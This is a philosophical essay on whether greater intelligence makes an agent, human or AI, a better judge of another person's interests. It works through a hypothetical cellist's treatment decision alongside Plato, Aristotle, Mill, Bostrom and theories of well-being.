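# Does greater intelligence make an agent a better judge of human interests?

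## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Moral philosophers and, more recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether greater intelligence makes an agent a better judge of human interests. The question arises because people often suppose that anyone much cleverer, whether a doctor, an official or a machine, would know better than they do what is good for them. A person's interests, or well-being, are what is good for that person. Intelligence is the general ability to form accurate beliefs, solve problems and find effective means to goals.

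In a hypothetical case, a retired music teacher who plays the cello every day has cancer. An adviser far more intelligent than her recommends chemotherapy, which would raise her chance of surviving five years from 60 to 75 percent but carry a one-in-three risk of leaving her fingers permanently numb. She understands the figures and says no. The adviser has read every relevant trial, reasons about them more reliably than she can, and thinks she is wrong about what is good for her.

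Anyone who sides with the adviser because of the adviser's intelligence infers from "A is more intelligent than B" that "A judges better than B what is good for B". Judging better here means being right more often about which of B's options would leave B better off. The inference is plainly false as a universal law, because more intelligent people sometimes judge worse. It is more plausible as a tendency, with greater intelligence improving this kind of judgement when other things are equal. But other things are seldom equal, and in this case the teacher knows a good deal about her own life that the adviser does not.

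### Four steps that people run together

Arguments that begin with a superior intellect and end with that intellect in charge pass through four claims:

1. More intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs in general.
2. This accuracy extends to what is good for a particular person.
3. What the agent says and does follows its judgement.
4. The better judge should decide.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the inference. Steps 3 and 4 are further conclusions people draw from it, and each needs its own support. The adviser could know everything about tumours but nothing about what the cello means to this patient. Or the adviser could see that she would be better off untreated, but recommend the drugs because the hospital earns money on them. Even an adviser who judges correctly and speaks honestly may have no right to overrule her, because knowing more than someone does not obviously confer that authority.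 Treating her against her will for her own good would be paternalism, which many people reject even when the paternalist has the facts right.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies a careful version of the argument to superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human in nearly every field. He argues that if ethical questions have correct answers that thinkers can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than people do. It would also be better at predicting the results of policies. People could therefore hand over many investigations and decisions to it. Bostrom does not assume step 3. In a separate section, he insists that the designers must give the system friendly motives because its intellect does not guarantee them.

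However, Bostrom counts an intellect as superintelligent only if it far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom" and social skills. If those fields include judging what is good for people, a superintelligence judges it well by definition, and step 2 needs no separate argument. It would then be an open question whether an agent that outdoes everyone at mathematics, engineering and planning meets the definition.

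A shorter statement of the claim appears in *Principle of epistemic deference*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site. It summarises a principle from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Deferring means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without having reached it oneself. A person can defer about a belief and still make the decision themselves. The music teacher could accept the adviser's 75 percent figure without checking any of the trials, and still decline the drugs. The principle as summarised doesn't specify whether humanity should defer only about beliefs or about choices as well.

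*The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum post, goes further and denies that the steps are separate. It argues that recognizing value is part of intelligence, so a superintelligence would see what is valuable, including humanity, and act to preserve it. Much of its evidence is geometrical, such as the facts that hexagons tile a surface efficiently and that spheres enclose the most volume for their area. These facts, which a capable mind would surely discover, have no evident bearing on whether a cellist should risk her fingers.

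### Intelligence, knowledge, experience, wisdom and good will

Researchers don't agree on a definition of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six candidates, including performance on IQ tests, efficiency in learning and the ability to predict, and proposes one that combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on what existing definitions share to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, which is much of why step 1 is believable. But to judge someone's interests, an agent needs several things besides the ability to form accurate beliefs, including information to base them on.

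Judging a person's interests well requires knowledge of that person. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) imagine a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. The junior doctor can have this knowledge without being more intelligent or a better cardiologist.

Experience is different again, since it comes from having dealt with cases. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that a young man can master geometry and yet lack prudence, or practical wisdom, because prudence deals with particular facts that people come to know only with time. In his example, someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will cure fewer people than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. A machine that had studied millions of medical records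 might not lack experience as a young man does, but it would still need to know the particulars of the patient it was treating.

Wisdom is harder to define. Johnson and colleagues treat it as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone cannot solve, such as those involving values that share no common scale or choices that change what the chooser wants. The teacher's problem involves both, because she must weigh years of life against music, and after two years with numb hands she might care about other things. Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, discuss a letter to an advice columnist from a woman whose husband lectures their guests about politics. They suggest that an intelligent but self-focused person might list the husband's offences and so make the quarrel worse, while a wise person would consider his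 motives, how the guests saw the matter, and whether the habit would pass after the election.

Among people, intelligence and wisdom are only weakly correlated. Grossmann and Brienza report weak positive relations between wise reasoning and standard measures of intelligence, and *How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development* reports a correlation of about 0.3. If both scores follow the usual bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random is also the wiser about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. These figures come from human test-takers, so they cannot show whether the relation holds far beyond the human range of intelligence. They also depend on how psychologists measure wisdom, which is disputed.

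Good will is the most familiar thing that intelligence does not guarantee. Aristotle defined cleverness as the ability to carry out the means to any given end, and noted that people call both the prudent man and the villain clever. A lack of good will seems to be a problem for step 3, because an adviser could know what is good for us and do something else. Aristotle thought it also made the adviser a bad judge. He argued that reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what the good is, and that vice distorts a person's view of that premise, so nobody can be prudent without being morally good. Swindlers are a difficult case for this view, because they often have to see exactly what would be good for their victims in order to take it away. Perhaps vice distorts people's view of their own good more than their view of other people's.

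### What "good for a person" means

The inference also assumes that there are facts about human interests for the adviser to get right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories into the standard three groups.

According to hedonism, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of animal pleasure. A hedonist would ask the teacher how much enjoyment each course would bring, counting both the misery of the treatment and the evenings with the cello.

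Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Hurka, in *Value Theory*, illustrates the difference from hedonism with a man who wants his co-workers' respect and happily believes he has it, while they ridicule him behind his back. A hedonist would say he has lost nothing, since his pleasure is intact, but a desire theorist would say his life is worse because he lacks the respect he wants. Many desire theorists count only desires about the person's own life, and some replace her actual desires with the ones she would have if she were rational and fully informed.

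Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On one version, perfectionism, these things are good because they develop characteristic human capacities, including reason. The teacher's playing might be good for her as an achievement, even on days when she doesn't enjoy it.

The inference requires that the teacher could be mistaken about which course is better for her. All of the theories allow this, though they differ in how much an outsider would have to learn from her.

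None of them is a theory of what is morally right. Giving money to charity may be morally good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Scanlon (2011), in *Ideas of the Good in Moral and Political Philosophy*, traces the conflict through the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that we have reason to do what is best for ourselves and reason to do what is best "from the point of view of the universe", with no higher principle to decide between them when they conflict. If the teacher wanted the drugs after all, but they were scarce and another patient stood to gain more, it might be right to refuse them to her even though they would be good for her. Bostrom's claim about superintelligence concerns ethics, so it does not by itself justify the inference. An agent with superb moral judgement might conclude that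 her interests should give way, but however good that conclusion was, it would not show how well the agent understood her interests.

### Means and ends

Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and take their ends as given. A physician, for example, deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. Modern philosophers mostly allow that people can reason about ends too, but the distinction is still useful because the case for inferring better judgment from greater intelligence is much stronger for means than for ends. How likely the drugs are to work and how often they cause numbness are questions about means, and the adviser's intelligence helps a great deal in answering them. Whether a longer life without the cello would be better for this woman than a shorter one with it is a question about ends. Bostrom draws the distinction in passing. He claims without conditions that a superintelligence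 would be better at finding means to given aims, but he claims that it would be better at ethics only so far as reasoning can reach correct answers.

Two of Hurka's examples show what better information can and cannot correct. Some people want money only because they think it will make them happy, then get it and find they are no happier. They had a false belief about means, and a better-informed friend could have warned them. Sigmund Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers so that he could think clearly. Telling him that the drugs would relieve the pain would not have helped. An adviser who thought the refusal was a mistake would have needed a view about the worth of clear thought in a dying man's life.

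The line is not sharp. The teacher may be wrong about what life without playing would be like. An adviser who had followed hundreds of injured musicians could tell her how they fared, and she might then rank her ends differently. But even experts who are given the same facts sometimes disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians the same 50 written cases. Each case offered two medically reasonable options, chosen so that either one served some values at the expense of others: respect for the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and fairness. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option. They may have disagreed partly because they made different guesses about how the patients would fare. It is also not always obvious which values a choice involves,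 since physicians who labelled the options agreed with one another only 59 percent of the time. But it is hard to see how more medical skill alone would have made the panel agree.

Chandak and colleagues also put each case to 12 AI language models, ten times per model. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and a model's answers were no less consistent where the physicians disagreed most. A patient who saw such consistent answers could easily conclude that the question had one medical answer. *Computer knows best?* (2019) discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, and raises a related worry that the value judgements behind such recommendations may be fixed in advance and hidden from both doctor and patient. A program that ranked treatments by expected survival would put chemotherapy first both for the music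 teacher and for a patient with the same tumour who had never played the cello.

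## Why have people thought that the more intelligent know what is good for others?

Most people trust doctors and ship's captains to make life-and-death judgements, and one of the oldest arguments for rule by the wise starts from that trust. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates compares a city to a ship whose captain is strong but rather deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They dismiss the one man who studies the seasons, stars and winds as a stargazer. Socrates argues that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as a sick man goes to a physician.

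Plato's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trained physician or pilot judges better than patients and passengers what will benefit them.
2. Governing is a skill of the same kind.
3. People who practise such a skill aim, as practitioners, at the good of those in their care.
4. So people are better off when those who have mastered the skill of governing govern them.

Earlier in the dialogue, Plato has Socrates argue that practitioners aim at the good of those in their care, as a true physician prescribes for the patient's good and not his own. A character called Thrasymachus objects that shepherds fatten sheep for themselves or their masters. Socrates answers that a shepherd, considered purely as a shepherd, cares only for the good of the flock, and that a man who tends sheep in order to eat them is acting as a diner. This makes the premise true by definition, but the people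 who actually tend sheep may still do so for their own benefit.

It is plausible that experts know the best means to an end, but Plato noticed that they may not know whether achieving it will benefit someone. In the *Gorgias*, he describes a pilot who brings passengers safely from Egypt, charges them a couple of drachmas and remains modest, because he cannot tell which of them he has benefited by saving them from drowning. Plato thinks that a passenger with a severe and incurable disease has gained nothing by surviving, and that it cannot be better for a vicious man to live. Similarly, an oncologist can know how to prolong the music teacher's life without knowing whether the extra years would benefit her, since that depends on what they would be like for her. However, Plato would not have let the passengers decide for themselves, since he thought philosophers could learn the answer.

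Plato thought the skill of governing depends on knowledge of an eternal and unchanging good, and that cleverness was not enough to reach it. His rulers need a good memory and a quick mind, but also honesty, courage, temperance, a long education and as much experience as anyone else. He warned that the most gifted minds turn out exceptionally bad when badly educated, because great crimes take a strong nature. He also did not count skill at reading people as wisdom. He imagined the keeper of a huge animal who learns which sounds soothe or enrage it and sets up as a teacher, calling whatever the animal enjoys "good" without knowing what is good for it.

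Some of Plato's remarks count against trusting the more intelligent. Adeimantus, another character in *The Republic*, complains that people who argue with Socrates feel trapped like weak draughts players facing a better one, with no reply left even though they were right. A much cleverer adviser could probably win an argument with the music teacher whichever side it took, so losing to it should worry her less than it might.

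Near the end of the Republic, Plato has Socrates claim that a flute-player knows whether a flute is good, while the flute-maker has to take the player's word for it. By the same reasoning, a person might know better than any expert how well her life suits her. Paul Shorey, who translated the passage, cites the poet Coleridge for the opposite view, that a groom knows more about horses than his master does. Another weakness of the comparison is that a flute-player has tried many flutes, while the teacher has lived only one life and has never had numb hands.

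### Aristotle on people who are better off ruled

Plato also held that everyone is better off governed by something divine and intelligent. He has Socrates explain that this is ideally a person's own reason, but that those whose reason is too weak should be governed by someone else's. Shorey suggests that Aristotle may have taken his theory of slavery from this idea.

In *Politics*, Aristotle argues that people with the foresight to plan are masters by nature, and that people who can only carry out those plans with their bodies are slaves by nature. He compares this to how the soul rules the body, the intellect rules the appetites and people rule tame animals, and he thinks the ruled party is better off in each case. He concludes that people who can follow reasoning but not produce it are better off under a master.

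The analogies don't support that conclusion. A slave, unlike a body, has a good of his own that his ruler can neglect. Aristotle tries to get around this difference by calling the slave a living but separated part of the master's body, so that the two share an interest. But he concedes later in the work that a master rules mainly for his own benefit, and considers the slave's good only because he would have nobody to rule if the slave died. He also thinks tame animals are better off because people preserve them. That equates an animal's good with staying alive, which Plato's pilot was careful not to do, and farmers preserve many animals only until slaughter.

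Aristotle also had no way to tell who was a slave by nature. He wrote that nature would like to give slaves and free men different bodies, but that the opposite often happens, and that nobody can see the beauty of a soul. He knew that armies enslaved people of the highest rank, and that Greeks preferred to call only foreigners slaves. So even if some people would have done better under wiser direction, he had little reason to think that Greek households had enslaved those people. And if a person can follow reasoning that someone else supplies, a wiser neighbour could explain the reasons and leave that person free to act on them.

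### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill's argument relies mainly on the judges' experience, though it looks like a case for intelligence. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposes to decide which of two pleasures is better in quality by asking people who know both. If all or nearly all of them prefer one, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. Mill was confident that such judges would choose a life that used their higher faculties, and he concluded that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. If the fool disagrees, Mill wrote, it is because he knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both.

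Mill therefore relies on two claims: that people who know both ways of living judge between them better than people who know only one, and that intelligent people are the ones who know both. But an intelligent person may not know both. By Mill's test, a cellist of ordinary intelligence who also enjoys wine can say whether an evening of chamber music is better than an evening of good wine, while a brilliant physicist who has never cared for music cannot. Intelligence matters indirectly, because Mill requires judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, and nobody can enjoy following a proof without being able to follow it. For pleasures that don't require such ability, greater intelligence does not make someone better qualified to judge.

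Socrates may not know both sides, either. He has eaten and drunk, but perhaps never with the fool's untroubled contentment. Mill also has to explain why some people who know the higher pleasures sink into idleness anyway. He suggests that they lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they devoted themselves to the lower ones. That is probably true of some of them. But if Mill disqualified every judge who preferred the lower pleasure, his test could never show that the lower pleasure was better.

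For the music teacher, the most competent judges would be cellists who took the drugs and lost the feeling in their fingers. An adviser that has only read about such cellists can pass on what they report, but it isn't one of these judges, however intelligent it is. Even the cellists' verdict might not fit her. When competent judges disagree, Mill lets the majority decide. That may be a sensible way to rank pleasures in general, but she might resemble the minority.

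### Extra votes for the educated

Mill did give intelligence a role of its own in politics. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he proposed giving nearly every adult a vote and some adults several. He argued that when two people disagree about business they share, the wiser one's opinion deserves more weight. He would have liked to test education directly, but no trustworthy examination existed, so he suggested using occupation as a rough guide, because he thought a foreman was on average more intelligent than a labourer, and a banker more intelligent than a shopkeeper.

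But this argument applies only to shared decisions. If a matter concerned only one of two people, Mill thought that person could follow their own opinion, however much wiser the other was. This fits his principle that each person is usually the best judge of their own interests. He also insisted that the educated should never have enough extra votes to outweigh everyone else.

When Mill wrote, the working class had no members of its own in Parliament, so other classes judged its interests for it. Mill did not accuse the members of wanting to sacrifice working people, but he doubted that they ever looked at a question from a working man's point of view. He wrote that almost all the leading members took it for granted that the employers were right about strikes, although anyone who had studied the matter knew that the workers had a case. If Mill was right, educated people of good will were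 misjudging the interests of people whose lives they did not share.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the political philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He sorts citizens into "hobbits", who ignore politics, "hooligans", who follow it as fans follow a team, and "vulcans", who reason from evidence without bias. He thinks most people are hobbits or hooligans and nobody is a perfect vulcan. One vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to inform themselves. Brennan considers several remedies, including requiring people to pass an exam to vote and giving extra votes to those who pass one.

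To show that epistocracy would serve people's interests, Brennan must show that knowledgeable voters would choose policies that work better, and would choose them with everyone's good in view. There is a serious case for the first claim, since a voter who understands how rent control affects the housing supply is better placed to vote on it. The second is more doubtful. Political knowledge is spread unevenly between social groups, so an electorate chosen by examination would differ from the population in income, race and sex. Brennan replies that people mostly vote for what they take to be the national interest, and that knowing what your problems are is different from knowing which policies would solve them. That is a fair point about policies, but no civics examination tests whether voters know what other people's problems are, and those who passed would need to learn this from the people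 affected.

### Deferring to a superintelligence

Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, which the EA Forum entry summarises, relies only on the greater accuracy of a superintelligence's beliefs, not on a comparison with doctors or pilots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom qualifies this by saying that its beliefs are more likely to be true "probably, on most topics", so it could still be less reliable than people on a few. Anyone who applies the principle to the music teacher's choice must also assume that her interests are not one of those few topics.

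Bostrom introduces the principle while discussing what final goal people should give a superintelligence. Earlier generations held moral views that now look appalling, and we are presumably making serious mistakes of our own. Writing our present convictions into a very powerful system might make those mistakes permanent. Bostrom therefore suggests having the system work out what is right, or what we would want if we had thought longer and knew more. This argument is a good reason not to treat current human opinion as final. But Bostrom is comparing a superintelligence with humanity as a whole on questions such as ethics, where no individual has special access to the answer. The argument is weaker in the teacher's case because she does have special access to some of what matters, such as what playing is like for her.

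In an essay for the University of Cambridge, the philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold hope for machines that are "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". They point out that people treat one another and other animals badly. They argue that a superintelligent machine that behaved only as well as we do would amplify our faults, so for our own safety we should want it to behave much better. They expect such machines to be intelligent enough to do so, because if there are ways to become more ethical, the machines will be better than us at finding them.

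Price and Vold see two difficulties with this hope. People would have to tell the machines what to look for, but we are confused about our own ideals, and different communities disagree about them. And if the machines succeeded, people might end up living in what they call "a well-curated moral zoo", behind fences too well made to notice. Their everyday example is an AI system that allocates resources in a health service more fairly than people can. The designers would have to specify its goals correctly, and senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. But a machine could divide a scarce drug fairly without knowing which patients would be glad they had taken it.

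### How badly people judge their own interests

One could also support the inference by showing that people are poor judges of their own good. Psychologists have found errors in affective forecasting, or predicting how one will feel. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked junior academics how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure, a permanent post. They expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But among academics whose tenure had been decided in the previous five years, those refused it were not reliably less happy than those granted it. The teacher could be making the same mistake about life without the cello.

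Another common error is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is immediate. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked employees in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week, then let them choose again when the time came. Many who had planned to eat fruit took something less healthy.

These results show that people make mistakes about their own good, but not that someone more intelligent would make fewer. To show that, a researcher would have to compare their judgments. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), a study of affective forecasting by Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, compared two sources of information instead. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Knowing the other woman's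 rating roughly halved the error. She did not have to be more intelligent to help, because she had already met the man.

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly uses findings about human error to defend paternalism. If a man mistook antifreeze for a sports drink and wouldn't believe a warning, she would grab his arm to stop him drinking it. She thinks many ordinary choices are similar, because people smoke, overeat and run up debts through errors in thinking that undercut their own goals. In her view, education and incentives help too little, as about 20 percent of American adults still smoked when she was writing. She concludes that the government should ban cigarettes and trans fats, require restaurants to serve smaller portions and limit how much people can borrow, provided that each measure does more good than harm.

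But Conly does not make the inference. Because everyone shares these weaknesses, Conly denies that they justify giving one group power over another, and wants an elected government to pass the laws. Legislators have the same flaws as the smoker and may be no more intelligent, but they can presumably decide better because they make the rule in advance, with the statistics in front of them and without a craving for nicotine.

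Most of Conly's examples are also about means. Smokers typically wish they had never started, so a ban would help them get what they want. The music teacher's refusal is different unless someone can point to an error in her thinking. Even if she has overestimated how unhappy she would be without the cello, she might reply that she cares about playing as well as being happy. Evidence about happiness alone could not show that she was wrong.

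### A good overall record can hide a weakness

Many of these arguments rely on a judge's general reliability, which can mislead. Suppose a person faces 1,000 questions about what would be good for her, 900 about means and 100 about her own ends. A highly intelligent judge correctly answers 95 percent of the questions about means and 55 percent of those about ends. The person herself correctly answers 60 percent of the questions about means and 80 percent of those about ends. The judge is right more often overall, on 910 questions to her 620, but less often about her ends.

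| Who answers | Right about means (of 900) | Right about ends (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 855 | 55 | 910 |
| The person | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| The judge on means, the person on ends | 855 | 80 | 935 |

The judge answers 910 questions correctly and the person answers 620. Someone who saw only these totals would naturally let the judge answer everything, and would get 25 more questions wrong than if the person had answered the ones about her own ends. The judge's high total comes almost entirely from questions about means, so it is very weak evidence of how well the judge does on questions about ends.

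The totals also treat every question as equally important. The judge is ahead by 315 answers on means and behind by 25 on ends, so the person's own answers would be worth more overall if each question about ends mattered more than 12.6 times as much as each question about means. Whether to give up music could easily matter that much more than which of two similar pills is better for nausea.

Many real decisions depend on both kinds of question. Suppose the teacher will choose well only if she is right about both what the drugs will do and what matters to her, and that errors about one are independent of errors about the other. The judge alone would get both right about 52 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.55), and the teacher alone 48 percent (0.60 × 0.80). If she relies on the judge about the drugs and on herself about what matters, she will get both right 76 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.80).

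If the judge were right about 90 percent of the questions about ends, she would do well to take its advice on those too. To divide the labour, someone also has to sort the questions correctly, which can be hard. But nobody can tell which policy is best from the judge's overall score, or from how well it does at mathematics and medicine.

### Who has counted as more intelligent

The inference also has a political history, which Stephen Cave (2020) traces in *The Problem with Intelligence* from Plato and Aristotle to the twentieth century. For most of that period, according to Cave, Europeans valued piety and other virtues above mental ability, and rulers claimed power by divine or inherited right. From the seventeenth century, Europeans who were conquering and enslaving people overseas needed a moral justification, and they found one in Aristotle's argument. They ranked races by supposed mental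 ability and judged those at the bottom unfit to govern themselves. Rudyard Kipling called colonised people "half-devil and half-child" and presented ruling them as a duty.

Nineteenth-century scientists tried to justify the ranking by measuring skulls, but the evidence did not support it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", believed that poor people were poor because they were less intelligent, and that society should discourage them from having children. Intelligence tests became the eugenics movement's main tool, although Alfred Binet had designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special education. During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to rank racial groups, and his work contributed to segregation and stricter immigration laws. Those laws kept out many Jews from central and eastern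 Europe as Nazism was gaining strength. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

Cave says that this misuse does not discredit the whole science of measuring intelligence, on which he takes no position. It does not refute the inference either, since people can use a true principle as a pretext. But it is a reason to distrust those who draw the inference. The people who made the rankings generally put themselves at the top, and they often had something to gain. Cave notes that colonial powers treated their superior technology as proof of superior intellect. Better ships and guns did show that Europeans knew more about how to achieve certain ends, but not that they knew or cared what was good for the people they conquered.

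In *When to Trust Your Superiors*, a post on the blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan responds to a commenter who claimed that when the superior rule the inferior, the inferior benefit too. Caplan thinks this is true under two conditions. The superiors must understand better how the world works, and they must care at least moderately about the people they rule. The parents of a young child usually meet both conditions. A shrewd slave-owner meets only the first, and uses that understanding at the slave's expense.

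Caplan believes that educated voters in rich democracies often meet the conditions too, because people vote for what they see as the public interest and the educated have more sensible views about policy. He argues that less educated people would be better off if none of them voted. But he adds that voters give almost no weight to the welfare of foreigners, and that many electorates have given little or none to the welfare of some groups at home, as white Americans and white South Africans did with black people. So Caplan thinks that whether rule by superiors is better for everyone depends on whom the superiors care about.

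This explains much of what went wrong in Cave's cases, but Caplan's conditions don't guarantee good judgement. He has in mind mainly an understanding of means, such as the effects of government policy. Mill's members of Parliament could have understood those effects well, and had some concern for working people, and still have misjudged what a strike meant to the strikers. Parents judge a child's interests well partly because they live with the child and see every day what frightens or delights it.

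## Does what is good for a person depend on that person's own point of view?

How much an outsider can learn about a person's good without asking them depends on what that good consists of. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists should therefore expect different things from a very intelligent adviser.

A hedonist would want the adviser to know what the music teacher's experiences are like. Since people often forecast their own feelings badly, an adviser that had followed many patients might predict her feelings better than she can. But she is better placed to say how much an evening with the cello pleases her now. An adviser that could scan her brain might reduce that advantage, but someone would first need to match patterns of brain activity with what people said they felt.

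On a desire theory, an adviser has to learn what a person wants, and that person already knows many of her own wants. But getting what she wants might not benefit her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel also points out that someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but would love it.

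Outsiders seem to have the best chance of judging what is good for a person if an objective-list theory is true, because what belongs on the list does not depend on what that person feels or wants. Scanlon would include enjoyable experiences, valuable relationships and achievements. He thinks an achievement improves a person's life only if it is worth pursuing for reasons other than that improvement. Proving a theorem qualifies, but setting a world record for eating cheese does not. A good mathematician could judge the worth of a theorem without meeting the person who proved it.

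But a list does not determine how much each item matters for a particular person. Suppose the adviser scores the teacher's prospects out of ten. With the drugs she would get 8 for friendship, because she would probably have more years with her friends, but only 2 for achievement. Without them she would get 6 for each. The drugs are better for her if achievement carries less than a third of the weight, and worse if it carries more. So an adviser with the right list and scores could still reach the wrong answer. If the correct weights are the same for everyone, a clever enough philosopher might discover them. But if they depend on her temperament and on what she has built her life around, the adviser still has to learn about her.

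### What a better-informed self would want

Many desire theorists discount wants that rest on mistakes by asking what the person would want if she knew more. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds up this theory in stages:

1. Something is good for a person if she wants it. This fails if she wants a drug without knowing its long-term effects.
2. It is good for her if she would want it once she knew all about it and its consequences. But she might misunderstand the information, or know the facts about an option without knowing what it would be like.
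3. It is good for her if she would want it after experiencing every life open to her, with enough intelligence and rationality to learn from them. But a self that had done all this would have different needs from hers.
4. It is good for her if this informed self would want her, as she actually is, to want it.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of why the last stage is necessary. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts. Her fully informed self would not want to look it up, because she would already know the time.

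Richard Brandt's version of the theory, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is close to the second stage. Brandt asked which desires a person would keep after repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

Peter Railton reached the fourth stage in *Moral Realism* (1986). He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and no faults in reasoning. A+ then considers what he would want himself to want if he were back in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make his stomach worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids even though he also knows how little Lonnie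 would enjoy them. On Railton's account, clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie and milk is not.

In Railton's view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. Those same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want this. Other people can discover them, and a competent doctor would recommend clear fluids without imagining an ideal Lonnie. An ideal-adviser theorist can therefore accept that a superintelligence might know a person's interests better than the person does. However, some of the relevant facts concern how that person's desires would respond to information. Two patients with the same tumour could learn everything about living with numb hands and still want opposite things for themselves.

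As Sobel recounts, the philosopher David Enoch has asked why desire theorists should correct people's desires. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make it wrong. Enoch argues that improving people's desires likewise makes sense only if the desires track a good that exists independently of them. Sobel replies that desire theorists add information so that people know what their options are really like. Someone who wanted to find out which ice cream you like best would have you clean your palate between flavours, without having to believe that any flavour is best apart from your liking it.

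This dispute affects what an adviser could do for the teacher. If Enoch is right, her informed desires are at best a way of detecting what is good for her, and the adviser might have a better one. If Sobel is right, her informed response determines what is good for her, and the adviser can only try to predict it. Sobel's reply is convincing about ice cream, since a person can clean their palate between tastes, but it is less clear that anyone could experience one life without it affecting their response to the next.

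### Can one adviser know every life?

Sobel himself raised this problem in an earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He argued that nobody can evaluate certain lives without living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to judge another fairly. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he thought the most plausible solution was for the adviser to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it, and someone who suddenly recalled a devout life along with a thousand others might no longer understand what devotion had meant. Sobel also worried that the process might drive the adviser mad, or that an adviser who had known far better lives might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the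 actual person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing peach ice cream over licorice leaves your tastes unchanged. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer either. Don Loeb, also in 1995, added that learning enough to judge what is good for a person might take lifetimes, and that each new discovery could change the judgment. He thought it implausible to avoid this problem by counting only the science of the person's own day.

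In *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's argument, the writer Gwern replies that these are human limitations, which a sufficiently powerful mind need not share. This answers the worry about lifetimes well, but it is a weaker answer to Rosati, because the more powerful and adaptable the adviser becomes, the harder it is to see why its preferences would still be the person's own.

Other defenders lower the standard. Gwern cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who would compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that was accurate but not perfectly precise. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. That might be enough for the music teacher, because she has to compare only two kinds of life and some cellists have known both. But Norlin's definition has odd results for people who can't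 understand much. Lonnie could understand dehydration if a doctor explained it. A two-year-old with the same illness could not, but the milk would be just as bad for the child.

### Would the adviser still speak for the person?

Rosati had another objection, which applies even if an ideal adviser is possible. She thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. For example, a man might freely point out his friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, his informed self must feel for them in a way that he does not, and it may then wish he were kinder. But he might not care what that self wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate might not care what an imaginary chocolate-loving self would order.

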